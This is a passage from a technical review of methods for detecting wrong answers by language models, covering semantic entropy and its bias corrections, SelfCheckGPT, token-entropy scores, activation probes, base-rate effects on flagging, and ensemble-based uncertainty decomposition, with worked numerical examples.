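The classifier was trained on questions with known answers, and it performed worse when those questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

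An AUROC of 0.79 means that, in about a fifth of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the method gives the wrong answer the lower entropy. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because a wrong answer that the model gives consistently has an entropy near zero. Others come from how the method groups answers by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

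Longer texts need another step because a model that writes the same biography twice may mention different facts each time, and these differences are weak evidence of how sure it is of any of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split each biography into claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. They then collected three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the entropy over the six questions.

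One test of semantic entropy used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. With so few claims, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, or more if false claims cluster in certain biographies. The method's main source of mistakes was generated questions that missed the point of the claim.

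### Meanings the sample missed

Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low. Suppose a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, so the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two sampled answers agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The sample size also limits the estimate. Ten answers can give at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 meanings and the true entropy is 3.00.

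The Good–Turing estimate, described earlier as a way to estimate missing mass, indicates how much a sample has missed. In the groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, two of the ten answers have a meaning that appears only once. The estimated missing mass is therefore 0.2, and the estimated coverage, which is the rest, is 0.8. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, convert coverage into an estimated number of meanings. With k meanings seen in n answers, f₁ of them only once, the estimate is

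number of meanings = k / coverage = kn / (n − f₁) = 4 × 10 / 8 = 5

The conversion treats coverage as the share of meanings seen, but the Good–Turing formula estimates the share of probability seen, which is how *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) defines coverage. The two shares are equal only if unseen meanings are, on average, as likely as seen ones. Here the four seen meanings hold an estimated 0.8 of the probability, an average of 0.2 each, and the conversion assigns the remaining 0.2 to a single fifth meaning. If that 0.2 were split among 20 rare meanings with a probability of 0.01 each, the true number of meanings would be 24.

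The Chao–Shen estimator, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, corrects the entropy itself. It multiplies each group's share p by the coverage C and divides each term by the probability that such a group would appear at least once in n draws:

H = −Σ [Cp ln(Cp)] / [1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ]

In the example, the shares become 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. A meaning with probability 0.08 appears in only 57% of samples of ten, so the formula increases that meaning's term to make up for similarly rare meanings that did not appear in the sample. The correction raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45 nats.

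If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. If all ten agree, the corrected entropy is still zero, so the correction cannot detect uncertainty that does not appear in the sample. McCabe and colleagues handle the first case by making a second estimate of the number of meanings from the entailment model's probabilities for each pair of answers. They then calculate coverage by dividing the number of meanings observed by the larger of the two estimates, or by the second estimate if every answer is unique.

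They tested this on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Since the true entropy is unknown, they used semantic entropy computed from 100 samples as the reference and measured how close estimates from ten samples came to it. On biomedical questions, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 1.3 to 1.4 nats, depending on the model, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for the Chao–Shen estimate and 0.8 to 0.9 for their own estimate. The 100-sample reference is probably somewhat too low because it uses the same uncorrected formula.

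More accurate estimates of entropy do not necessarily detect errors better. The AUROC depends only on how a method ranks answers, so if all the entropies were too low by the same amount, correcting them would leave the AUROC unchanged. In practice, McCabe and colleagues' corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than either uncorrected version, although their estimate of the number of meanings did better still.

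McCabe and Huang compared ordinary semantic entropy with several other entropy estimators, including a new one of their own, using five models and six collections of questions. Their estimator was the most accurate in simulations with more categories than samples. Most of the alternatives detected wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy did. Five of these, including Chao–Shen and the new estimator, performed almost identically, with average AUROCs within 0.001 of each other.

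### Using degrees of similarity

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers, and the result can depend on the order of the answers. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise semantic entropy for this. The usual algorithm saves time by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group. Suppose the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, C starts a new group and the entropy is 0.64 nats. If B comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is zero.

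Kernel language entropy compares answers in pairs instead of sorting them into groups. It gives each pair a weight, from 0 if the answers contradict each other to 2 if each entails the other. From these weights it builds a similarity matrix, called a kernel, and computes −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the matrix's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and replace the group probabilities. With the settings McCabe and colleagues used, two answers that entail each other score 0.54, two unrelated answers 0.65 and two contradictory ones 0.69. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the method takes as much computation as semantic entropy because it can use the same samples and entailment model.

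Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, address a problem with longer answers, which rarely match exactly. If ten answers form ten groups, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 nats whether the answers almost agree or have nothing in common. Their nearest-neighbour entropy is

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

where f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, measured for instance by how many words they share, and τ controls how much the closest answers dominate the sum. The score falls as answers gain close neighbours.

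In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on question answering, nearest-neighbour entropy ranked first, and a kernel method using only the text of the answers did worse than discrete semantic entropy. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, the kernel method was among the best, nearest-neighbour entropy ranked sixth of eleven, and discrete semantic entropy ranked lower still. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the rankings seem to depend on the questions and settings as well as on the methods.

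### Checking single sentences

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks a response one sentence at a time. It samples more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with every new response. One version uses an entailment model to estimate the probability of a contradiction and averages over the n new responses:

score = (1/n) Σ P(response j contradicts the sentence)

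Suppose a biography gives Leeds as someone's birthplace. Of five new biographies, three give other towns, each with a contradiction probability of 0.9. One also gives Leeds, with a probability of 0, and one does not mention a birthplace, with a probability of 0.1. The score is the average, (2.7 + 0 + 0.1)/5 = 0.56. The biography that omits the birthplace lowers the score almost as much as the one that gives Leeds, although it provides no evidence about the birthplace. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this by asking about each claim directly, but it requires many more calls to the model.

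SelfCheckGPT also differs from semantic entropy in that it scores a particular answer rather than the question. In the example with groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the semantic entropy is 1.17 whichever answer the user sees. If the entailment model makes no mistakes and different groups contradict each other, SelfCheckGPT gives a score of 0.5 to a new answer that matches the group of five and 0.9 to one that matches a group of one.

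### Cost and grouping mistakes

In a blog post on their paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, and suggest that about five samples are enough. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives 5 to 20 samples as the typical range. The number of comparisons, each made in both directions, depends on how much the answers vary. Ten answers with the same meaning require nine comparisons, while ten with different meanings require 45. To reduce this computation, researchers have trained probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations without repeated sampling.

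Taking more samples helps only up to a point. Li and Du's detector improved rapidly between three and ten samples but improved little more with 20 or 50. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), semantic entropy with ten samples was no better than with five on three of the models tested.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that mistakenly merging different meanings hides uncertainty, while splitting paraphrases exaggerates it. In the running example, merging the groups of 5 and 3 would lower the entropy from 1.17 to 0.64 nats, and splitting the group of 5 into 3 and 2 would raise it to 1.50. Farquhar and colleagues' system wrongly merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to the question of what encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is correct.

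Automatic methods often make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. McCabe and colleagues had a person group GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions with several correct answers, such as naming a continent. When the answers to a question differed in meaning, the automatic methods agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs. *Anchor and Check* found that 8% of a sample of 200 merged pairs clearly should not have been merged. For the short answers in that study, replacing a simple text match with an entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

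The method can fail on text unlike the entailment model's training data. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), an entailment model put all the sampled programs into one group for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, so the entropy for those tasks was zero and detection was close to chance. Grouping programs by what they do instead produced more varied groups and better detection.

### Comparisons from 2026

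In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text output. They tested four models (two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) on 500 open-ended questions from each of three collections. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and collection.

| Method | Responses per question | Average AUROC |
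|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 |
| Kernel language entropy | 5 | 0.78 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 5 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers | 1 | 0.77 |
| The same, averaged over repeated responses | 5 | 0.83 |

The three newer sampling methods outperformed semantic entropy slightly but fairly consistently. SelfCheckGPT did better in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the kernel and nearest-neighbour methods each did better in 11.

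The last two rows come from a prompt that asks the model to list several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. A single response to this prompt detected errors slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples. The difference was largest for GPT-5-mini, where the single response averaged 0.82 and semantic entropy 0.72. Having the models reason and then state one confidence did worse, averaging 0.72 across all 12 combinations. The comparison is not exact, because the methods that ask for probabilities also produce their own answers, but accuracy was about 70% in each case.

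Repeated sampling is still useful, since averaging the stated probabilities over five responses raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83. Disagreement between answers and stated confidence seem to provide partly different information. Wang and Zhang found that methods combining several signals did well under most conditions, though no method was best under all of them.

Scores are much lower on other benchmarks. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.60, and approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached at most 0.58. The paper's own detector, which combined semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.82 in its best run.

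Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, on three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were staying faithful to a supplied text, answering short questions, writing long answers, and recognising questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the measures varied considerably across tasks and models. A high AUROC on trivia questions is therefore poor evidence that the same detector will find unsupported statements in a summary.

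## Detecting errors from token probabilities and internal activations

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one, but generating even one answer produces information beyond its text. For each token, software can record the log-probability, ln p, of the token the model chose and the entropy of the probability distribution over all the tokens it could have chosen. Anyone who runs the model can also record its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes to predict the next token.

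### How averaging hides a guess

Suppose a model writes "She was born in the northern English city of Leeds". It gives each of the first nine words a probability of 0.99, with one alternative at 0.01. For the last word it gives five cities a probability of 0.2 each, so it is guessing. Now suppose it writes a correct ten-word answer that could be phrased in many ways, and at every word it gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and one alternative 0.2.

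| | Leeds answer | Freely worded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of −ln p | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy (nats) | 1.61 | 0.50 |

Both averages make the correct answer look more suspect, because nine near-certain words dilute the guess about the city. Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is, equals e raised to the average of −ln p, so it ranks the answers the same way. The maximum picks out the guess, but it would also pick out a harmless word with many synonyms, and longer answers are more likely to contain one.

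### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum. They set up a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that an answer's token entropies come from the same distribution as those of right answers. To estimate this reference distribution, they pool the token entropies of answers that a grader has marked right. F₀(z) is the share of the pooled entropies that are at most z, and the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is

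CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

The test flags an answer if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 80% of the pooled entropies are at most 0.21, 86% are at most 0.50 and 98% are at most 1.61. The Leeds answer then scores √(0.80 × 0.98) = 0.89 and the freely worded one scores 0.86, so the Leeds guess now ranks as slightly more suspect.

F₀ describes single tokens, and the largest of many entropies is usually high, so a score of 0.89 does not mean that only 11% of correct answers score higher. If tokens are independent, a correct answer of ten tokens has an 18% chance of containing a token with entropy above the 98th percentile, and one of 50 tokens has a 64% chance. A long correct answer is therefore more likely than a short one to exceed a fixed threshold.

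The method comes with two guarantees, both of which assume that the token entropies of right answers are independent draws from one distribution. At most 738 right answers are enough to estimate F₀ to within 5 percentage points everywhere, with 95% confidence. The other guarantee limits false positives:

false positive rate ≤ exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)²/(ln d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, μ₀ is the average entropy for right answers, μ is a higher value that sets the threshold, and d is the vocabulary size. The bound falls exponentially as answers get longer. Villani and colleagues prove a similar result for false negatives, assuming wrong answers have higher entropy on average.

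For short answers, however, the limit is nearly useless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a gap of 0.5 nats between μ and μ₀, the limit on the false positive rate is 94% for a 15-token answer and falls to 5% only at about 800 tokens. Computing entropy over just the 20 most likely tokens reduces the length needed for a 5% limit to 54 tokens. The typical answer in the experiments was 4 to 15 tokens long, depending on the benchmark.

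They tested the score on ten models, including four from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, and eight benchmarks of questions and mathematics problems. The median AUROC over the 80 model-benchmark pairs was about 0.65. The typical gain over perplexity was only 0.007, though it was consistent enough to be statistically significant. The entropy distributions for right and wrong answers differed but overlapped heavily. In the median case, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between right and wrong answers.

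Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score. This probably did little to inflate the results, because the score barely depends on which answers are in the reference. When they replaced half of the reference entropies with entropies from wrong answers, the median AUROC stayed at 0.65. A version that pools all answers, and so needs no labels, did at least as well as the labelled one. The score seems to work by combining two numbers, and the comparison with known right answers adds little.

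The score was also statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy, which needs several answers to the same question. But semantic entropy did poorly in this comparison, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with an average of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 experiments on other models. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, did better than the new score on seven of the eight benchmarks for GPT-4o-mini, but did worse on all eight for Llama 3 8B, where it was often close to chance.

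### Log-probabilities as a time series

The mean and the maximum ignore token order. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small neural network that takes the whole sequence of token probabilities as input, without the words themselves. For each token, the network receives 20 log-probabilities, those of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, and five numbers computed from them. These include the chosen token's rank, the entropy of the alternatives, and how sharply the model's certainty changed from the previous token. The network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, averages its internal state over the 15% of positions where that state is strongest, and outputs a probability that the answer is wrong.

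They measured performance with macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are justified) and recall (the share of wrong answers flagged). Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for recognising right answers, so detectors that flag everything score poorly. On a test set where 67% of answers are wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.80 but a macro-F1 of only 0.40.

HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses from four kinds of task and tested on those four and six others. Using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.67. A much larger classifier trained on the text of the same responses reached 0.62, so the log-probabilities carry information that the wording does not. On computer code, HALT scored only 0.48, while the average entropy of the alternative tokens alone scored 0.67.

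Shapiro and colleagues also argue that order matters, because every model that read the sequence scored at least 0.55, while the best model given only summary statistics scored 0.43. However, guessing classes at random in proportion to their frequency would score 0.51. Since the summary-statistics model did worse than that, something besides the lack of order information lowered its score, perhaps a threshold that did not suit the new tasks. The gap therefore overstates the value of order.

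Other models wrote most of the test responses, and Llama only computed the probability of each token. These results therefore show whether a response is unusual according to Llama's probabilities, which may not match the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. In a smaller test on Llama's own answers, HALT had an AUROC of 0.90 on questions about a supplied passage, 0.65 on conversational questions and 0.59 on news summaries.

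### Wrong answers with near-certain tokens

All these methods fail if a model assigns probability near 1 to each token in a wrong answer, as Mudgal found for very small models. The models' mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 model-benchmark pairs.

One of Mudgal's examples casts doubt on the measurement. A model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a four-option question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five draws would include three or more other letters only about once in 100 million attempts, so the recorded entropy probably does not describe the choice of letter. Gemma 3 1B is a more convincing case. It often gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so neither its token entropies nor repeated sampling revealed the error.

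### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. To train one, researchers collect answers labelled right or wrong, run each through the model, and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. This gives a list of numbers h for each answer, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

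P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If there are only two activations, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.4, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7 and the probability is 0.67. Training sets the weights to minimise the logarithmic score on the labelled answers.

A linear probe has to be tested on answers kept out of training, because with 4,096 weights and a few hundred answers it can usually fit even random labels perfectly. If it works on the new answers, the information lies along a single direction in the activations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) points out that this is a stronger finding than success with a more flexible classifier. In a variant of the method, *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first converts the activations of Gemma 2 9B into 131,072 features meant to be easier to interpret, then fits the probe to the 100 features that most favour the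 wrong token over the right one.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to detect errors without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained the probe to predict that label from the model's activations for a single answer. The probe worked even on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. On new tasks it detected errors better than probes trained on whether answers were correct, but worse than semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers. Like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

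### A test that two methods could not pass

Some recent probe results look far better. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared detectors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four datasets, using up to 400 answers from each. Linear probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, and probes with extra layers were at most 0.01 better. Two sampling methods, self-consistency and EigenScore, had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.54, which is about chance. Self-consistency measures the agreement among five sampled answers, and EigenScore measures how widely the activations behind ten sampled answers are spread.

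The sampling methods failed because of the test design. The datasets supplied one right and one wrong answer for each prompt. The probe used these supplied answers, but the sampling methods used only the prompt and answers newly generated from it. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both members of a pair, apart from random variation, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 however well it measures the model's uncertainty. Aiersilan gives the same explanation and does not treat the result as evidence against sampling methods in general. When Villani and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate its own answers, EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74.

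The same design favours the probes. A language model wrote the wrong answers in one dataset, HaluEval, and some of the probes' near-perfect score there (0.998) may come from recognising that model's style. Each test used about 80 answers, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of almost 0.04. Aiersilan also reports the score from the best layer, although using one fixed layer per model would have lowered the score by at most 0.02. A probe averaged only 0.69 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, where models wrote their own answers.

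Aiersilan found another useful signal in attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. On HaluEval, where the prompt includes the relevant facts, the spread of these weights in the first layer detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. It did not work well on datasets whose prompts lack those facts.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

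Half of Aiersilan's answers were wrong, but errors are much rarer in many real uses. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 180 of the 200 wrong ones and 980 of the 9,800 right ones, so only about 16% of the 1,160 flagged answers are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
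|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 93% | 99% |

Even when only 2% of answers are wrong, the detector may be worth using, since a person who checks only the flagged answers reads 12% of them all and finds 90% of the errors. Automatically blocking every flagged answer would be much less attractive, because it would remove more than five right answers for each wrong one. For half the flagged answers to be wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.8%.

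Catching 90% of errors at that false alarm rate is also optimistic. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) tested linear probes that score individual tokens. When the probes wrongly flagged 10% of the non-hallucinated tokens, they caught 17% to 74% of the hallucinated ones, depending on the dataset. If a detector with those rates screened answers of which 2% were wrong, 3% to 13% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

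In *HalluScan* (2026), models hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions (average AUROC 0.66), 74% of general questions (0.55) and 93% of science questions (0.60). *HalluScan* attributes much of the variation in AUROC to the error rates. But a change in the error rate alone does not change an AUROC, so the differences must come from the questions, the kinds of error or chance. The commonsense AUROC is especially uncertain because it depends on very few wrong answers.

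### New subjects and closed models

A probe trained to detect errors in one subject area may miss them in another. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on neuron activations in six subject areas and tested each one on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every model, classifiers did worse outside the area they were trained on, and the neurons associated with errors differed between areas. Using a probe in a new field, such as medicine or law, therefore requires labelled answers from that field, at least to test the probe.

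Detectors also transfer poorly between models. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the version of HALT trained on Llama to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The version trained on Qwen fell from 0.63 to 0.51 on Llama, no better than random guessing. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor once labelled responses exist, and the same training procedure gave scores of 0.59 to 0.67 on eight models with up to 70 billion parameters. A provider's model update may still make a detector obsolete without warning.

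Users of commercial models usually cannot see activations, so only developers and people who run open-weight models can use probes. Some providers release the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Shapiro and colleagues found that these cover at least 95% of the probability in the 12 models they checked, so users lose little by not seeing the rest. When a provider releases no probabilities, a user can pass the finished answer through an open model and examine that model's response to it. Most of HALT's tests worked this way, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the same idea to activations, with a probe on a separate "observer" model. An observer can be used to detect conflicts between an answer and a supplied document or facts the observer learned in training. It does not provide access to the original model's uncertainty, so this method can easily miss a well-phrased guess about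 something neither model has learned.

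## Separating random errors, systematic errors and ignorance

Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on varying errors, each mixed with right answers. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary. Probes on internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors.

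### The Semantic Energy argument

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, describe a model that has seen plenty of training data about one question and very little about another. Asked each question five times, it gives five matching right answers to the first and five matching wrong answers to the second, so semantic entropy is zero for both. They add that in some datasets nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong, but only the worst of their four results is that high, at 44% for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese questions. The other three were 25%, 23% and 14%.

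Their remedy uses logits, the raw scores z that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities:

p(v) = e^z(v) / Σ e^z(u), with the sum over all tokens u

Logits of 5 and 3 give two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 15 and 13. Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level, which Ma and colleagues expect to be higher on subjects the model has trained on more. They therefore average the negative logits of the chosen tokens over all answers with the same meaning, and treat a high result as a warning.

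On questions where every answer matched, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy's is always 0.5. The logits therefore carry some information that entropy lacks, but the score still ranked the wrong answer as safer in a third or more of the pairs of right and wrong answers. One reason may be that the training loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues concede that logits reflect confidence only as a side effect of how networks are initialised and regularised.

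They also argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty in the matter itself, as when a question has several right answers) and misses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. But semantic entropy can also capture epistemic uncertainty. A person has only one birthday, so a question about its date has no aleatoric uncertainty. If a model knows nothing about the person and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates, the entropy is 5.9 nats, all of it from missing knowledge.

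Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) derive a general version of this point in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. If a model is calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions equals the aleatoric uncertainty plus the information in the context that the model fails to use. Entropy therefore includes ignorance, provided the model's probabilities reflect it. In Ma and colleagues' example they don't, so no amount of resampling will reveal the ignorance.

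### Disagreement between models

One way to look for hidden ignorance is to consult other models that fit the training data about equally well. In Bayesian statistics, the training data D do not select a single setting of the parameters θ. They give every setting a probability. Averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by these probabilities, gives p(y | x, D) for answer y to question x, and the entropy of this average splits into two parts:

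H[p(y | x, D)] = E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The first part is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The second is the mutual information between answer and parameters, which measures how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Researchers usually call the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard for choosing which examples to label, deciding when to abstain and recognising unfamiliar inputs.

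Suppose two equally plausible models answer a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total entropy (nats) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Two models that confidently disagree and two that are both unsure have the same average prediction, 50%, and the same total entropy. They differ only in how that entropy splits into disagreement between the models (mutual information) and the average uncertainty within each model. But if both models give "yes" a 99% probability and the answer is "no", both parts are close to zero and don't reveal the error. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) defines a "systematic gap" as the divergence of the models' average prediction from a reference distribution. The mutual information plus this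 gap equals the models' average divergence from the reference. When the reference is the truth, nobody can compute the gap without knowing the answer.

The label "aleatoric" is also unreliable. Two models may both assign an answer 50% probability because the outcome is random, or because they both lack the same fact.

### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

Researchers cannot average over every setting of a large network's parameters, so they average over a small number of settings. For an ensemble, they train the same network several times from different random starting points. Dropout sampling needs only one trained network and switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction, so each pass uses a slightly different network. A Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained parameters and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. If a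 small change to a parameter raises the loss steeply, the data determine that parameter well and its distribution is narrow. In each case, the estimated mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Early tests mostly used image classifiers. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several such methods on increasingly distorted images. All of them became less reliable as the distortion grew, and ensembles generally held up best. Later results cast doubt on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reports a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatoric estimate was also about as good as the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar images, which is what the epistemic estimate is meant to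 do.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) shows that part of this overlap is arithmetic. Suppose an ensemble gives "dog" an average probability of 2% and "cat" 98%. With fifty members, one can be certain of "dog" and the rest certain of "cat", so the whole entropy of 0.098 nats is mutual information. With five members, at least one must be uncertain to produce that average. The most extreme split has four members certain of "cat" and one giving "dog" 10%, which makes only 0.033 of the 0.098 nats mutual information. For a small ensemble of confident models, the decomposition must therefore classify most of the uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever its real source.

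Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, but adding ensemble members raised it again. On images from classes left out of training, the aleatoric estimate often worked better than the epistemic one.

### Ensembles of language models

A true ensemble of language models requires pretraining several of them, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly used models that others had already released. They compared 72 combinations of public models, such as the same model trained twice with different random seeds, and also trained their own small models that predict text character by character.

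The ensemble members' predictions were pooled by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The ensemble's spread is the members' average loss minus the pool's loss, and it is zero if all members agree. The pool's remaining loss above the unavoidable minimum comes from errors the members share, so disagreement cannot reveal it. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one model family, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the spread by 31% and the shared part by 42%. If the spread made up 20% of the members' average avoidable loss before the increase, it would make up about 23% afterwards. The exact share depends on the unavoidable loss of real text, which nobody knows.

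Cheaper ensembles lose most of the disagreement. Developers can train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. If the runs share a fraction s of their training, the proportion of spread lost compared with fully independent models is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445

Branching halfway through training loses 63% of the spread, and branching only for the last tenth loses about 82%. Some teams train several sets of small add-on parameters (LoRA) on one pretrained model. In the character models, LoRA pairs that started 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half the spread of full branches from the same point. Together with the formula, this implies that the LoRA pairs kept only about 8–15% of the spread of independent models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test dropout or Laplace approximations on language models,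 but they expect methods that vary a single trained solution to have the same weakness.

### Using other developers' models

Models from different developers can serve as an ensemble. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled answers from five such models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured a model's aleatoric uncertainty as the average dissimilarity among its own answers, and its total uncertainty as the average dissimilarity between its answers and those of the whole group. Their epistemic estimate is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a model repeats one wrong answer, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0, so an average dissimilarity of 0.6 from the group's answers gives an epistemic estimate of 0.6.

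With ten samples each, total uncertainty detected errors better on average than self-consistency on all ten tasks. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The epistemic estimate was most useful where self-consistency fails. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal variation, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. When used alone to decide when to abstain, it did worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks, and especially badly on news summaries, where models can disagree because many different summaries are acceptable.

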